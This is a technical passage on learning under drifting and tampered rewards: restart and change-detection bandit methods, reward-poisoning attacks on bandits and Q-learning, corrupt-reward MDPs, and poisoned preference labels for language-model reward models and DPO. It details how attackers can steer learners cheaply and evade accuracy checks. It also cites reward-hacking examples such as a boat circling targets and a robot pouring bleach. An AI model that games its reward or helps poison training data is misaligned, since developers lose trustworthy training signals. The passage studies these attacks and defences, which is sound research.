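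$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_a\big|\mu_{t+1}(a)-\mu_t(a)\big| \le V.$$

For the two routes, $L = 2$ and the total movement is 0.8. If the routes had drifted steadily between the same end points, the movement would still be 0.8 but $L$ would be a million. In the coin-tossing game, the means jump by 1 in about half the rounds, so $V$ has to be about $T/2$. Besbes and colleagues prove that regret must grow in proportion to $T$ whenever $V$ grows in proportion to $T$.

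### Restarting on a schedule

Rexp3 runs Exp3 for $\Delta$ rounds, discards what it has learned and starts again. A larger $\Delta$ gives Exp3 more time to learn between restarts but makes it rely more on outdated rewards.

Within a batch, Exp3 loses at most $2.62\sqrt{\Delta K\ln K}$ compared with the best fixed action for that batch. This bound holds for arbitrary rewards, so unlike UCB's bound, it still applies when rewards drift inside the batch.

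The best fixed action for the batch may itself fall behind at times. But if the means move by a total of $V_j$ during batch $j$, it is never more than $2V_j$ behind. Any action with a bigger lead at one moment would have been ahead for the whole batch, and so would have been the best fixed action itself. Drift therefore costs at most $2V_j\Delta$ per batch. Adding up the batches gives a bound of about

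$$2.62\,T\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{\Delta}} + 2\Delta V,$$

and Besbes and colleagues balance the two terms with $\Delta = (K\ln K)^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$.

For ten actions, a million rounds and $V = 10$, this means restarting about every 6,100 rounds. The regret is of order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, or about 46,000. With the constants and the logarithm included, the bound is about 283,000, or 0.28 per round.

No algorithm can improve on that order by more than a constant factor. Besbes and colleagues prove this with an adversary that divides the game into batches and gives one randomly chosen action a small lead in each. In the example, the lead can be 0.046 in batches of about 4,640 rounds. As in the earlier lower bound for fixed odds, a lead this small is hard to detect, and by the time the agent finds it, the lead is about to move.

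They also simulated Rexp3 on two actions whose mean rewards followed opposite sine waves, for up to 40,000 rounds. With $V$ fixed at 3, regret grew roughly as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{2/3}$. When $V$ grew in proportion to $\sqrt T$, regret grew as $T^{0.92}$, somewhat faster than the predicted $T^{0.83}$.

The schedule depends on $V$, which a designer usually has to guess. The table shows how a wrong guess affects the bound when the true $V$ is 10.

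| Assumed $V$ | Rounds between restarts | Cost of relearning | Cost of drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28,450 | 74,600 | 569,000 | 643,600 |
| 10 | 6,130 | 160,700 | 122,600 | 283,300 |
| 100 | 1,321 | 346,100 | 26,400 | 372,500 |

A designer who is unsure is safer guessing high. A guess that is ten times too low makes the batches 4.6 times too long, and the drift term grows by the same factor. If the guess is ten times too high, the batches are 4.6 times too short, but the relearning term grows by a factor of only about 2.2, the square root of 4.6.

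### Sliding windows and Exp3.S

A sliding window keeps only the most recent rewards, say the last 5,000, while discounting gives older rewards gradually less weight. Both suit steady drift because the agent never has to start over, but the window length or discount rate is again a guess.

Fixed restart schedules are inefficient when changes are few and abrupt. Over $T$ rounds with $L - 1$ changes, restarting every $\Delta$ rounds adds regret of about $T/\sqrt\Delta$ from relearning and up to $\Delta$ from reacting late to each change, ignoring the number of actions. The best choice of $\Delta$ gives total regret of about $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, or 21,500 for nine changes in a million rounds. Restarting exactly at the changes would reduce this to about $\sqrt{LT}$, or 3,200. Wei and Luo (2021) report in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* that earlier methods with fixed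 windows or discount rates also did no better than $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ on problems harder than basic bandits.

Exp3.S, from the 2002 paper by Auer and colleagues, is designed for problems where the best action changes a few times. After each update, it gives every action a small equal share of the total weight. An action that has done badly therefore keeps at least about $e/(KT)$ of the total, or one part in 3.7 million in the example. If the action becomes good, its share has to grow by at most about that factor, however long the action was bad.

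The guarantee for Exp3.S limits the comparison and leaves the rewards arbitrary. It bounds switching regret, which compares the agent with the best sequence of actions that has at most $L$ stretches. If the designer knows $L$, the bound is

$$2.62\sqrt{KT\big(L\ln(KT)+e\big)},$$

or about 106,000 for ten stretches. Nine changes in the means can't use up a variation budget of more than 9, so Exp3.S has a much better guarantee than Rexp3 when the designer expects a few large changes. Rexp3 is the safer choice when the means may move a little in every round.

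### Restarting only when something has changed

A change detector tries to restart the agent at the right moments without knowing $V$ or $L$. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, add one to an ordinary bandit algorithm as follows:

1. Take each action on a list of probe actions once. For ten unrelated actions, the list contains all ten.
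2. Run the bandit algorithm for a longer stretch, then probe again.
3. After each probe, test whether that action's mean reward has changed.
4. If it has, erase all the data and restart the algorithm.

Without the probes, the router might never notice that a neglected route had improved.

One suitable test, the generalized likelihood ratio test, splits an action's $n$ recorded rewards at every possible point $k$ and computes

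$$k\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:k},\hat\mu_{1:n})+(n-k)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{k+1:n},\hat\mu_{1:n}).$$

Here $\hat\mu_{i:j}$ is the average of rewards $i$ to $j$, and $\mathrm{kl}(p, q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins with chances of heads $p$ and $q$. The result is large when two separate averages fit the data much better than one. The test signals a change if the result exceeds a threshold such as $\ln(n^{3/2}/\delta)$, where a smaller $\delta$ means fewer false alarms.

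Suppose a route delivered 80 of its first 100 probes on time, and its on-time rate then drops to 20%. With $\delta = 0.001$, the test detects the drop after about 22 more probes. If the router probes each route once every 50 rounds, the delay is about 1,100 rounds.

Smaller changes take much longer to detect, since the number of probes needed grows with the inverse square of the change's size. The guarantee from Gerogiannis and colleagues therefore assumes that the changes are detectable and far enough apart. An opponent has no reason to make changes that meet those conditions, and the adversary with the 0.046 lead would violate them. Detection is better suited to changes with an ordinary cause, such as a cable failure.

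Some changes also don't require a restart. If the worst route gets even worse, the agent can carry on because the best choice stays the same. *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) therefore tracks only "significant shifts", which it defines by how much reward the agent's options have lost over time relative to the best action.

### A method that needs no estimate of the change

Wei and Luo's algorithm, MASTER, was designed to work without knowing $V$ or $L$ and without assuming that changes are far apart. It randomly schedules copies of a base algorithm over intervals whose lengths in rounds are powers of two. In each round, the scheduled copy with the shortest interval chooses the action and the others pause. Copies with short intervals are meant to detect large changes quickly, while those with long intervals are meant to detect small changes.

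Each copy also produces an optimistic estimate of the best available reward. MASTER restarts if a copy earns clearly more than the earlier estimates allow, because some action must have improved. It also restarts if the agent earns clearly less than the estimates, because its actions must have got worse. Wei and Luo stated a dynamic regret of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{LT},\; V^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\big\}$$

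for bandits and for several kinds of MDP.

Later work has cast doubt on the practical value of this result. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, showed that neither of MASTER's tests can trigger a restart in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion rounds. MASTER's stated regret bound also exceeds $T$ for runs shorter than about $4\times10^{14}$ rounds. In their simulations with five actions and 100,000 rounds, MASTER never reported a change. In one setting with 101 changes, a bandit algorithm with a likelihood ratio test reported 69 on average and had much lower regret than MASTER.

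Then Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, found an error in the proof. A lemma about the random schedule conditions on an event that changes the schedule's probabilities, but the proof still uses the original ones. They believe the error can't be repaired, so MASTER's bound currently has no valid proof. The error matters least for basic and contextual bandits, where, according to Wei and Luo, specialised algorithms from 2019 achieve near-optimal regret without being given $V$ or $L$.

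### Changing MDPs

An MDP's transition probabilities can drift as well as its rewards. Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, use one budget for each:

$$V^r=\sum_t\max_{s,a}|r_{t+1}(s,a)-r_t(s,a)|,\qquad V^p=\sum_t\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}|P_{t+1}(s'\mid s,a)-P_t(s'\mid s,a)|.$$

Their agent widens its confidence intervals to allow for drift, then plans for the most favourable MDP that fits its data. It restarts after each phase, and phase $i$ lasts $i^2/(V^r+V^p)^2$ steps. If the total variation $V^r+V^p$ is 10, phase 100 lasts 100 steps and phase 1,000 lasts 10,000.

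The regret is of order $(V^r+V^p)^{1/3}T^{2/3}DS\sqrt A$, up to logarithmic factors. The diameter $D$ is the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. The dependence on $T$ and on the variation is the best possible, because bandits are a special case with a matching lower bound. Limiting the variation with a budget also prevents the exponential regret that an opponent with full control of the transitions can cause.

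However, the guarantee requires that the agent be given the true variation within each phase as well as the total. The constants are also large. For a can-collecting robot that never resets, with two states, up to three actions, a diameter of 2 and a total variation of 10, the bound of Ortner and colleagues drops below the highest possible loss only after about 2.5 trillion steps.

DARLING applies change detection to MDPs. In occasional probing episodes, the agent acts uniformly at random and uses the results only to test for changes in rewards and transitions. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that its regret has the best possible order when the changes are far enough apart and random actions reach every state often enough. The second condition can be hard to meet. If an agent can reach a state only by taking a particular sequence of ten actions, with four to choose from at each step, random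 actions reach it in about one in a million episodes.

DARLING earned the most reward of the methods tested on ten benchmarks with abrupt changes, although nearly all of the experiments violated the theorem's assumptions. It is unclear how much of this success came from detecting changes. For ten states per step, four actions and ten steps, the theorem's formula gives about 52 probing episodes in a million, or roughly one sample for each combination of state, action and step. In the fastest-changing experiments, changes came about 76 episodes apart, far too often for such rare probes to catch each one. DARLING's strong base algorithm may also account for part of its lead.

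If the changes are partly predictable, forecasts can help. *Optimistic Regret Bounds for Online Learning in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes*, by Moon and Hashemi (2024), modifies the loss estimates in O-REPS so that the agent uses the forecast for state-action pairs it didn't visit and corrects the forecast for those it did. For example, if the agent visits a pair 1% of the time, the forecast loss is 0.4 and the true loss is 0.5, then the usual estimate after a visit is 0.5/0.01 = 50, leaving out a small exploration term. Theirs is 0.4 + 0.1/0.01 = 10.4, so the estimates are much less noisy. With full information and perfect forecasts, regret stops growing. But the regret is measured against one fixed policy, so this doesn't show that the agent tracks the changes.

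### Policies that take the reward function as an input

All these methods relearn at least part of the task after a change. An agent that has already trained on many reward functions could skip this relearning if told which one now applies. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) test this idea in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*.

The method applies to rewards made up of several components, such as a running robot's speed and the effort it uses. The agent collects experience while pursuing its main goal and stores the reward components separately. During training, it recalculates the reward of each stored step under a randomly chosen specification, for example one that penalises effort twice as much. The policy receives the specification as an input, so it can learn a different behaviour for each. By default, about half of the updates use the original reward.

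The extra training improved performance on the original goal by around 10% across 23 simulated control tasks. On three other tasks, Nauman and colleagues changed the specification after training, setting a different running speed, standing height or penalty on the robot's actions. Without further training, the agent with the extra training averaged 0.58 on these alternative goals, and an agent trained on a single reward averaged 0.26. The score of 0.58 was close to that of an agent that had also practised the alternatives and used three times as much experience.

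Performance fell as the new goal became less similar to the original one. An agent that has only practiced running has little experience of the states it would need for a very different task. The designer must also be able to calculate the alternative rewards from the stored data. Some of these rewards interfered with learning the main goal, and the method did not improve performance on that goal when the network was small.

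The evidence is experimental, with no regret bound against an adversary. The agent doesn't detect that the reward has changed, so someone has to supply the new specification. The policy will follow a mistaken or malicious specification as readily as a correct one.

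## Rewards tampered with before the learner sees them

The better an agent follows its rewards, the less tampering it takes to steer it. Suppose a router uses UCB to choose between route A, which delivers 80% of packets on time, and route B, which delivers 50%. The company that runs route B hacks the delivery reports to mark every packet sent by A as late. The true rewards haven't changed, but the router now receives an average reward of 0 for A and 0.5 for B.

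B is the better route in this altered problem, so UCB sends nearly all packets by B. Its bound limits regret, counted in altered rewards, to about 141 over 100,000 packets. Each packet sent by A adds 0.5 to that regret, so on average the router sends at most about 282 packets by A. The attacker has to falsify only the packets on A that really arrived on time, which number at most about 226 on average. Over 10 million packets this limit rises only to about 314, because UCB's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The router loses about 0.3 per packet in true reward, or about 30,000 over the first 100,000 packets.

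The attacker could try to make B look better instead, but this would require a far larger total change to the rewards. If the attack works, the router uses B almost all the time, so the attacker has to add more than 0.3 to almost every reward, which also comes to about 30,000.

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, proved that an attacker can do nearly as well without knowing the actions' mean rewards, even if the rewards have no lowest possible value. The attacker sees each action and its reward before the learner gets the reward. Whenever the learner takes an action other than the attacker's target, the attacker lowers that action's observed average to a safe margin below the target's. The total alteration grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds against both UCB and $\epsilon$-greedy, which takes the action with the best average except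 in a shrinking share of rounds, when it chooses at random. For UCB with ten actions and 100,000 rounds, if the attacker adds a margin equal to the noise level of the rewards, the theorem implies that the learner takes each of the other nine actions at most about 106 times, and so takes the target action in at least 99% of rounds.

### Why better regret makes the attack cheaper

Exp3 is vulnerable too. Ma and Zhou consider an attacker who raises the observed loss of every other action to 1 and leaves the target's loss alone. Exp3's regret bound holds for any sequence of losses, including this false one. If the target's loss is never above $1-\rho$, each use of another action adds at least $\rho$ to the regret in altered losses. With a regret bound of $R_T$, the learner can therefore take other actions at most

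$$\frac{R_T}{\rho}$$

times on average. The attacker pays at most 1 each time, so the same number limits the cost of the attack.

For ten actions, 100,000 rounds and $\rho = 0.5$, Exp3's regret bound of 2,146 allows at most 4,292 uses of other actions, or 4.3% of the rounds. For a learner with a higher regret of $T^{3/4}$, the limit would be about 11,200 uses, and the attack could require 2.6 times as much tampering. A learner with low regret quickly abandons actions that look bad, and the attacker needs to tamper with rewards only when the learner tries those actions.

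Ma and Zhou tested this on two actions with losses of 0.5 and 0, where the attacker wanted Exp3 to choose the first. Exp3 chose it in 81.5% of rounds in runs of 1,000 rounds, and in 98.5% in runs of a million. The attacker altered the losses by an average of 0.19 per round in the shorter runs and 0.01 in the longer ones.

The attack is harder if the target always has a loss of 1, because the attacker must lower the target's loss slightly as well. Against a learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$, the total alteration then grows as $T^{3/4}$. In runs of a million rounds, this attack made the learner choose the target 92.4% of the time, with an average alteration of 0.11 per round.

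### Agents that move between states

An attacker controlling an agent in an MDP has to account for how each reward changes the value the agent assigns to earlier decisions. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for Q-learning. A Q-learning agent estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the best action in the next state. The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so later rewards count for less.

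Suppose the attacker can change each reward by at most $\Delta$. A change of $\Delta$ at every step shifts a long-run value by

$$\Delta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that the agent's estimates eventually stay within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the correct values. The attacker can lower the estimate for one action and raise the estimate for another by at most this much, so it cannot reverse their order if the gap between their correct values is more than $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a gap of 1 between the best and second-best action in every state, the agent learns the correct policy despite any attack with $\Delta$ below 0.05. They also prove that an attack can succeed if $\Delta$ is more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ times the largest gap it has to reverse, which is 0.95 in this example. The two theorems don't establish whether an attack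 can succeed when $\Delta$ is between 0.05 and 0.95.

Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. This helps only if the attacker's limit doesn't grow with the rewards.

They also compare how fast different attacks work. A non-adaptive attack alters the reward based only on the agent's state, its action and the next state. An adaptive attack also uses what the agent has learned so far. Suppose the attacker wants to change the agent's behaviour at the end of a corridor, but the agent has learned to walk the other way. False rewards at the end of the corridor have no effect until the agent gets there. If the agent moves at random 10% of the time, and half of those moves go towards the end, it moves towards the end on about 1 step in 20. Reaching a state ten steps away then takes trillions of steps. In general, the time a non-adaptive attack takes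 can grow exponentially with the number of states.

An adaptive attacker can first reward the agent for walking down the corridor and then change what it does at the end. If there are several target states, the attacker starts with the farthest one and then steers the agent in ways that don't undo the earlier changes. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of steps this takes is polynomial in the number of states if there are few targets. With two actions and 10% exploration, each additional target multiplies part of their bound by 20. The attacker must also be able to alter rewards by more than the non-adaptive attack requires, and must know the environment, the learning algorithm and the agent's current estimates.

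### When a state reports its own reward

In the corrupt reward MDPs of Everitt and colleagues, false rewards are tied to particular states, like the lagoon targets that the racing boat kept circling to hit. If the observed reward in any state can be false, no agent can be guaranteed to do well, because two worlds with opposite true rewards can look identical to it. Agents can do better with richer data or, if enough states offer high rewards, by choosing among those states at random.

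Richer data helps an agent work out the true rewards, as an example with two states shows. Each state has a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent sees a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. One of these rewards could be false, so the true rewards could be (0, 1), (1, 1) or (0, 0). Suppose the agent can also learn about each state's reward while it is in the other state, and it observes (0, 1) from both. Any other pair of true rewards would require both states to be corrupt, so the true rewards must be (0, 1).

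Everitt and colleagues use the term "decoupled feedback" for information about the reward in situations the agent isn't in. It could come from people who evaluate those situations, or from stories that describe them. Watching a human expert is less useful, because the expert's actions mostly show the value of states within a few steps of the expert's own. The method assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, so it doesn't help against an evaluator who has the same mistaken belief everywhere.

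With enough independent reports, the agent can learn every true reward in a finite time on average, but the proven upper bound on that time is very loose. For 100 states, 4 actions and an average of at most five steps between any two states, the bound is about 21 trillion steps. The proof uses an agent that moves at random, so an agent that planned its route should need far fewer.

### Choosing at random among good options

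If richer data isn't available, an agent can avoid relying on the single state that looks best. A quantilising agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, picks one of them at random and stays there. Suppose there are $|S|$ states, at most $q$ of them are corrupt, and at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of them appear on the list. In the worst case the corrupt states are all on the list and have a true reward of 0. The agent's average true reward is then at least

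$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right).$$

With a higher $\delta$, the uncorrupted states on the list are better, but the list is shorter, so corrupt states make up more of it. The best choice is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, which gives an average reward of at least $(1-\sqrt{q/|S|})^2$. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent loses at most 0.06 per step compared with the highest possible reward. If two states out of ten are corrupt, it loses at most 0.69. That is still a large loss, but an agent that always goes to the state it considers best can lose 0.9 in the same situation.

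Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, up to four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. With four goal tiles, Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile and earned about 0.01 per step in true reward over a million steps. A quantilising agent with $\delta = 0.8$ earned 0.77 on average, although its results varied widely because some runs ended on the corrupt tile. With only one goal tile, the same agent earned 0.05. The list then had only two tiles, and the formula requires at least five at this setting.

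Adding randomness to the agent's actions works less well than quantilising. If a hundred actions lead to a corrupt state and one leads to an uncorrupted one, an agent that picks actions at random will nearly always reach the corrupt state. A quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states, so it has an even chance of reaching the uncorrupted one. In the boat race, going in circles scored only about 20% more than winning. Everitt and colleagues therefore expect that an agent that accepts a score about a fifth lower could choose among many policies that win the race.

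### Regret that grows with the tampering

Most defences for bandits limit the total amount of tampering rather than the number of corrupt states. If $c_t$ is the amount by which the attacker changes the reward in round $t$, the corruption budget is a number $C$ with

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}|c_t| \le C.$$

The aim is a bound on regret, measured in true rewards, that grows slowly with $C$. For example, ExpRb, a robust version of Exp3 from 2020, has regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln K} + KC\ln T$. With two actions, 100,000 rounds and the budget of 226 used against UCB, this comes to about 5,600, ignoring constants, compared with UCB's regret of about 30,000.

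The loss has to grow at least in proportion to the attacker's budget $C$. Suppose one of two actions always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. For the first $2C$ rounds, the attacker reports a reward of 0.5 whatever the agent does. Each report is wrong by 0.5, so this uses the whole budget. The agent can't tell the two cases apart, so it chooses the same way in both. Each choice loses 1 in one case and nothing in the other, so the losses in the two cases add up to $2C$, and the agent loses at least $C$ in one of them.

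The attacker can do more damage by hiding the good action when there are more actions to choose from. Suppose nine actions give a reward of 0, a tenth gives 1, and the attacker's budget is 1,000. The attacker changes the reward to 0 whenever the agent takes the good action and leaves the other rewards alone. In 5,000 rounds, the agent can take at most five of the ten actions 1,000 times or more. If the good action is one of the rest, the agent sees only zeros and misses out on more than 4,000 in reward. According to Di and Gu, Bogunovic and colleagues proved in 2021 that with $d$ unrelated actions, every algorithm has a regret of order $dC$ on some problem.

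In October 2026, Di and Gu matched this rate for linear bandits whose true rewards are also adversarial. In a linear bandit, each action has $d$ known features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. In their setting, the adversary chooses new weights in every round.

An attacker who can wait for a rarely used action does the most damage to methods like Exp3, which divide the observed reward by that action's small probability. Di and Gu's algorithm, CRW-FTRL, instead gives each action a radius. Altering a reward by 1 moves an action's estimate by at most three times that action's radius, whichever action the agent took. The radii never shrink, so alterations totaling $C$ move the estimate by at most $3C$ times the final radius. The algorithm then gives each action a bonus proportional to its radius, to compensate for tampering that may have made a good action look bad.

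Di and Gu's algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{dT\ln K} + dC$, up to further logarithmic factors. With $d = 10$ features, $K = 100$ actions, $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ rounds and a tampering budget of $C = 1{,}000$, the first term, for ordinary learning, is about 6,800, and the second, for the tampering, is 10,000. The best earlier bound, from Liu and colleagues in 2024, has the same tampering term, but its ordinary learning term is about 31,600 in this example. Di and Gu also cover infinite sets of actions by replacing them with a fine grid, but the grid is too large to compute with when there are many features.

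The agent needs the value of $C$ in advance, and an overestimate loosens its regret bound. True rewards in this model lie between −1 and 1, so regret over $T$ rounds can't exceed $2T$. With ten features, the tampering term alone reaches that limit when $C = T/5$.

Ma and Zhou tested what happens when the attacker exceeds the assumed budget by attacking ExpRb for a million rounds in the example with losses of 0.5 and 0.

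| Budget assumed by ExpRb | Amount the attacker spent | Rounds in which ExpRb took the worse action |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17,300 | 98.3% |
| 15,800 | 103,000 | 89.7% |
| 251,000 | 368,000 | 63.2% |

When ExpRb assumed a larger corruption budget, the attack required more corruption and was less effective. However, the attacker exceeded the assumed budget each time, so the guarantee didn't apply. At the highest setting, the guarantee would not have been useful anyway, because the formula for ExpRb's regret gives about 7 million, seven times the largest possible loss. A corruption bound is therefore most useful when something outside the algorithm limits the attacker, such as a cap on the number of accounts that can submit ratings.

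### Training an agent against an attacker

Another approach is to train an agent on tampered rewards so that it learns its own defence. *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning Recover From Reward Poisoning Attacks?* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) does this with a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a neural network trained on many different tasks to predict the best next action from a record of past actions and rewards. On a new task, the DPT learns from the growing record without changing its weights, so false rewards in the record can mislead it.

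The AT-DPT method starts with a trained DPT and adds a second stage of training on 200 tasks, each with its own attacker. The attackers learn to reduce the agent's true reward, with a penalty for exceeding a budget. The agent learns from an oracle's correct answers to predict the best action given the altered record. Both the agent and the attackers improve over 20 rounds of training.

The main test had five actions with mean rewards between 0 and 1, and the attacker could alter the reward in 40% of the 500 steps. The table gives total regret, measured in true rewards. In the first column, each agent faces attackers that trained against the same kind of agent.

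| Agent | Trained attacker | Random alteration | No tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24 | 45 | 13 |
| DPT without the extra training | 59 | 27 | 12 |
| Thompson sampling | 94 | 19 | 9 |
| UCB | 88 | 18 | 16 |
| UCB without the most extreme rewards | 83 | 18 | 16 |

AT-DPT did much better than the other methods against trained attackers, including attackers trained against other agents. But when rewards were altered at random, it did worse than every other method in the table, which suggests that it had adapted to a particular kind of tampering.

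The attackers in the table added a fixed amount to each action's reward. Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained adaptive attackers, which could respond to the agent's past behaviour. Against these, AT-DPT's regret rose to 88, about the same as for the standard methods. A version trained against adaptive attackers had a regret of 37, but its regret without tampering was 21.

In a small grid world with two goals, AT-DPT earned a reward of 241 per episode against its own attackers, compared with 237 for a standard policy-gradient method. The difference is within the margin of error, but the standard method needed 100 episodes of practice on each new grid. AT-DPT has no regret bound, and its training requires an oracle that knows the best action, so it is limited to tasks that someone can already solve in simulation.

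### Poisoned preference labels

Developers of language models often train a reward model on pairs of answers, with a label showing which answer a person preferred. An attacker who swaps some labels changes the reward for every answer the model later scores. The usual training method assumes that if two answers have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, people prefer the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

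If 90% of people prefer the first answer, the correct difference in scores is $\ln 9 = 2.2$. If an attacker swaps 16.3% of the labels at random, the share favouring the first answer falls to $0.9\times0.837 + 0.1\times0.163 = 0.77$, and the difference in scores falls to 1.2. The first answer still scores higher, and random swaps can't change this until they reach half of all labels.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found a similar pattern in experiments with two reward models. In a model with 86 million parameters, swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average score difference between the preferred and rejected answers. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the same drop required swapping 32.6%. Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, which is how often it ranks a pair correctly, and this hardly changed. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by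 only 0.9 percentage points.

The weaker signal makes the reward model less useful for choosing between answers. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used the corrupted reward models to pick the best, and scored the choices with a reward model trained on clean labels. The improvement over a random choice shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. Yet even the model trained on 50% swapped labels gave its own choices higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the choices were steadily improving.

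Swaps do more damage when they target close pairs, where the two answers are nearly equal in quality. Wu found that swapping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping the clearest 30% left most of it intact. Asking raters to check their own labels may not reveal the swaps. Wu secretly showed 50 people the answer they had rejected as if it were their choice, and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. They failed to notice the switch in 91% of 200 cases.

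An attacker who can pick which labels to flip may also aim for a particular policy. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. Let the label $o$ be 1 if the rater preferred the first answer and −1 otherwise. The loss for a pair is $-\ln\sigma(oz)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $z$ measures how much more the policy favours the first answer than a reference policy does. Flipping the label changes the gradient of this loss from $-o\,\sigma(-oz)\nabla z$ to $o\,\sigma(oz)\nabla z$. Since $\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)=1$, the change is

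$$o\,\sigma(oz)\nabla z + o\,\sigma(-oz)\nabla z = o\nabla z.$$

In the simple policies that Yang, Xu and Lai study, $\nabla z$ is a constant $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' features. Each flip therefore pushes the training in a fixed direction, with a strength of at most $2\beta$. To make training end at a chosen policy, the attacker needs a set of flips whose pushes cancel the gradient $g$ of the clean loss at that policy. This takes at least

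$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips. If $\beta = 0.1$ and $g$ has length 50, an attacker who can flip only 200 labels can't reach that policy exactly, because it would take at least 250. The attack may need many more, or be impossible, and deciding whether a suitable set of flips exists is NP-hard in general. The certificate covers only the policy for which the developer calculated $g$, so the attacker might still reach another harmful one. In a neural network $\nabla z$ usually changes during training, and the effect of a flip is then no longer fixed.

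Training methods can correct for random swaps if the developer knows how common they are. If a share $f$ of the labels is swapped and a share $p'$ of the observed labels favours an answer, the original share was

$$p = \frac{p'-f}{1-2f}.$$

In the earlier example, this turns 0.77 back into 0.9. But if the attacker concentrates the swaps in one topic and reverses 80% of its labels, the observed share for the better answer in that topic is 0.26. A developer who assumes that 16.3% of labels are swapped everywhere would correct this to 0.14, even further from the true 0.9. Wu makes the same general objection to robust preference training, which assumes that the errors are of a kind the algorithm can identify and correct. The developer can discover the reversal only with some labels on that topic from a source the attacker couldn't reach.

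## Training against the worst reward that fits the evidence

A reward can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and his co-authors gave the example of a cleaning robot. A robot that cleans more ordinarily uses more bleach, so a designer might reward it for using bleach. The robot could then earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain. They remarked that such an agent has, in a sense, an adversarial relationship with its reward function, because it gains from any fault it can find there.

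When an agent picks the policy with the highest proxy reward, random errors in the proxy have much the same effect as errors chosen to mislead the agent. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good, and the proxy's error on each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors would do little harm if the agent picked a policy at random, because the average error would be 0. But the policy with the highest proxy reward has an expected error of about 3.2.

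The analogy fails in other ways. A real opponent can respond when the designer changes the agent, but a fault in a fixed proxy remains until the designer finds and repairs it. An opponent also looks for the most damaging error, while most of a proxy's errors may be harmless, so a designer who plans for the worst case may give up reward for no benefit.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested making the reward function an agent that hunts for such faults, an idea that adversarially trained reward models follow. Worst-case training leaves the proxy alone. Given a set $\mathcal R$ of true rewards that fit what is known, it looks for

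$$\max_\pi\;\min_{R\in\mathcal R}\;J(\pi,R),$$

where $J(\pi,R)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ under $R$. Everything depends on the set. If it contains every possible reward, no policy can do well, as in the mirror-image worlds of Everitt and colleagues. If it contains only the proxy, this is ordinary training.

### What a KL penalty protects against

Some common training methods already solve a problem of this form. Developers of language models usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which grows as the policy moves away from a trusted reference policy $\pi_0$. With a single state and a penalty of weight $b$, the agent maximises

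$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)\;-\;b\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

Extending a single-step result by Ortega and Lee from 2014, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, showed that this equals the agent's reward against an adversary with limited powers. The adversary may lower the reward of each action $a$ by an amount $D(a)$, where a negative $D(a)$ raises it, as long as

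$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{D(a)/b}\le 1.$$

To see why, let $w(a)=\pi_0(a)e^{D(a)/b}$, so that the numbers $w(a)$ add up to at most 1. Then $D(a)=b\ln\frac{w(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$, and the agent's average loss is

$$\sum_a\pi(a)D(a)=b\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\;+\;b\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{w(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

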